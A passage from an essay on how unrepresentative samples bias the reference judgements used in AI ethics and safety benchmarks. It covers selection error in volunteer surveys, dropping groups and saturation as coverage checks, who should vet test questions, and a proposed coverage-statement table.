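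Leaving offline people out altogether is much worse. Even if all 4 million online adults in the hypothetical country answered, the 24-point error would remain. A random sample of about four people would typically be as accurate.

The Indian vaccination survey was even less accurate. About 40% of Indian adults were active Facebook users. Yang and colleagues checked the survey against government vaccination records and found that, even after weighting, it overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by an average of 37 percentage points. In a typical week, its 25,000 answers gave an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of two people would. The American version collected 250,000 answers a week, but *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) calculated that in April 2021 its estimate was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than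 ten people.

Selection may not explain all of this. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the American study, argues that Meng's ρ is hard to interpret when people also misreport their behaviour. Some respondents may have falsely claimed to be vaccinated.

Comparing countries can increase the error, because the bias may differ between them. Yang and colleagues compared India and the United States during periods when their official vaccination rates were similar, averaging 35% in India and 40% in the United States. The rates in the Facebook surveys were 71% and 51%, which put India 20 points ahead when it was really 5 points behind. A benchmark that compares volunteers' values across countries could be wrong in a similar way.

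Volunteers can still be useful for tracking change. When Yang and colleagues used the Indian survey to estimate how much vaccination rose from week to week, the estimate was as accurate as one from a random sample of about 1,900 people, because most of the bias was the same each week and cancelled out. A large online panel might likewise show that views on divorce are changing without showing what share of the country accepts it.

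Selecting people at random doesn't guarantee accurate results either. A telephone survey that selected Indians at random and reached about 2,700 a week was still wrong by 14 points on average, probably because the people who answered differed from those who didn't.

For moral questions, the main difficulty is that researchers can't estimate ρ from the sample, since everyone in it took part. Yang and colleagues could calculate it only because the government had counted vaccinations, and no government counts the people who think bribery is justifiable. Meng suggests borrowing a plausible ρ from similar surveys where the truth is known. But ρ depends on the question, so its value for vaccination is a poor guide to its value for bribery. The formula gives researchers good reason not to trust a survey just because its sample is large, but they can't use it to calculate how wrong a particular moral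 survey is.

### Dropping groups and running out of new answers

A developer might try to use only the data she has to show that her coverage is adequate. She could remove one group at a time and recalculate the result. If the result hardly changes, she might argue that adding another group would hardly change it either.

Suppose her online sample has four equal groups, with approval of 72%, 70%, 70% and 68%. Removing any one group changes the average by less than a point. But including offline people, 30% of whom approve, would lower it by 24 points.

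Something similar could happen with safety ratings. Saakyan and colleagues found 485 comments in the D3 dataset that only one of their four groups of countries would judge offensive. For 289 of them, that group was the one with traditional values and an emphasis on survival. If D3 had recruited nobody from those countries, removing the other groups one at a time would not have revealed these 289 comments. CREHate, a set of hate-speech ratings from five countries, has no raters from that group. For about 11% of its items, only one of the three groups it includes objected, and the data can't show how many more items the fourth would have objected to.

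Removing groups is more informative when the result changes. If leaving out one small group moves the average by five points, the developer has good reason to worry about groups she never recruited.

She could instead keep interviewing people until they stop giving new answers, a point that interview researchers call *saturation*. This works reasonably well for people she can reach. If she interviews 60 randomly chosen people and none gives a new reason, people with reasons she hasn't heard probably make up less than about 5% of the population she samples from, because 0.95 to the power of 60 is about 0.05. But the interviews provide no evidence about people who had no chance of being selected.

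Adding countries doesn't solve this if a researcher recruits through the same platform in each one. She could collect every reason that internet users in 40 countries give about the trolley problem and still not hear the Yali's fear that killing one man would bring revenge on their village. In a multiple-choice test, respondents can't give an answer that isn't listed.

Both arguments assume that the missing people resemble the people in the data, which is what the developer needs to show. A better test is to sort participants by how close they are to being excluded. If 75% of daily internet users approve, 65% of weekly users and 50% of people who are rarely online, then offline people probably approve even less often. If approval is the same in all three groups, the developer has some reason to worry less. But someone who goes online once a month still has access to a phone or computer, and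 may differ from a neighbour who has neither. A household survey that records internet use would allow a direct comparison.

### Who can tell whether the questions are right?

All these methods take the questions as given. They may give a correct range for approval of an act, such as 28% to 88%, in a country where hardly anyone cares about that act.

Zahra and colleagues discuss a SimpleQA question that asks what year the municipality of Sonsón, in Colombia, was founded. The question has an official answer, but histories of the place that begin before the municipality existed don't fit it. Recruiting more Colombians to answer wouldn't help, because the test accepts only one date. An ethics test could likewise ask whether a dinner guest should finish his food, but leave out whether he may refuse to sit beside a man whose family wronged his own. Only someone who knows what people in the community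 argue about would notice the omission.

An opponent might reply that that person needn't live there. An anthropologist who has visited a village for twenty years may know its quarrels very well, and a woman who grew up in Mogadishu and now lives in Melbourne may know Mogadishu's just as well. They can also compare the test with ones from other countries and notice rules that residents don't mention because they take them for granted. Residents have blind spots too. A village chief may leave out the questions that young women argue about most, so it isn't obvious why his opinion of a test should count for more than the anthropologist's.

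Experts and emigrants are good at finding faults. If the woman in Melbourne says that a question would make no sense in Mogadishu, researchers should listen before they spend money on interviewers. But she can't assure them that nothing important is missing, because she may not know about disputes that began after she left. The anthropologist knows mostly what people were willing to tell him. To find out what either of them missed, researchers have to ask residents. The chief misses things too, which is a good reason to ask young women as well, but not to replace him with an anthropologist. Neither the anthropologist nor the emigrant can consent on a community's behalf.

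Zahra and colleagues' audit offers a little evidence about how well outsiders judge cultural content. One author, who grew up in Bangladesh, and a research assistant separately scored 52 SimpleQA questions, then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They reached 0.94 on whether a question demands a single answer, but −0.40 on whether a question leaves out the Global South or presents it through a colonial lens, even after the discussion. Two people scoring 52 questions is weak evidence, and neither took part as an expert on the places in the questions. Still, the result suggests that outsiders may find it easier to agree about a question's form than about its cultural meaning.

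A direct test would give the same questions to experts, emigrants and residents. Each group would separately mark questions that seem irrelevant and add any that are missing, and researchers would compare the lists. This takes far fewer people than measuring opinion, since even a dozen residents can reveal that the questions omit something they argue about every week.

### What should a coverage statement report?

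Zahra and colleagues want developers to disclose how they chose a test's topics, what language its sources are in, what counts as correct and who the raters were. They also say that members of the affected communities should review a test before anyone uses it to decide where to deploy an AI system. For reference judgements, developers should also report who couldn't take part and how much that could change the result. For a test that claims to describe the hypothetical country, a statement might look like this:

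| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Target population | All adults in the country |
| Who answered | 1,000 randomly chosen internet users, in the official language, in 2026 |
| Who couldn't take part | The 60% of adults who are offline, according to a 2025 household survey, and an unknown number of herders whom the census missed |
| Who declined | One community, which agreed to be mentioned but not named |
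| Result for the people covered | 70% approve |
| Range for all adults, with no assumptions | 28% to 88%, before sampling error |
| Any narrower estimate | 58% to 82%, if offline approval is within 20 points of online approval, which nobody has tested |
| Who wrote and checked the questions | Researchers abroad wrote them, and two emigrants but no residents checked them |
| What the data support | A comparison between a model and online adults, but not the whole country |

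If nobody asked participants whether they could read, the statement should say "not recorded", because readers may take a blank to mean that everyone could. It should also give a separate range for each important question, because the ranges have the same width but different endpoints. For example, if 5% of online adults approve of some other act, the range for all adults is 2% to 62%, which is enough to rule out a model's prediction of 70%.
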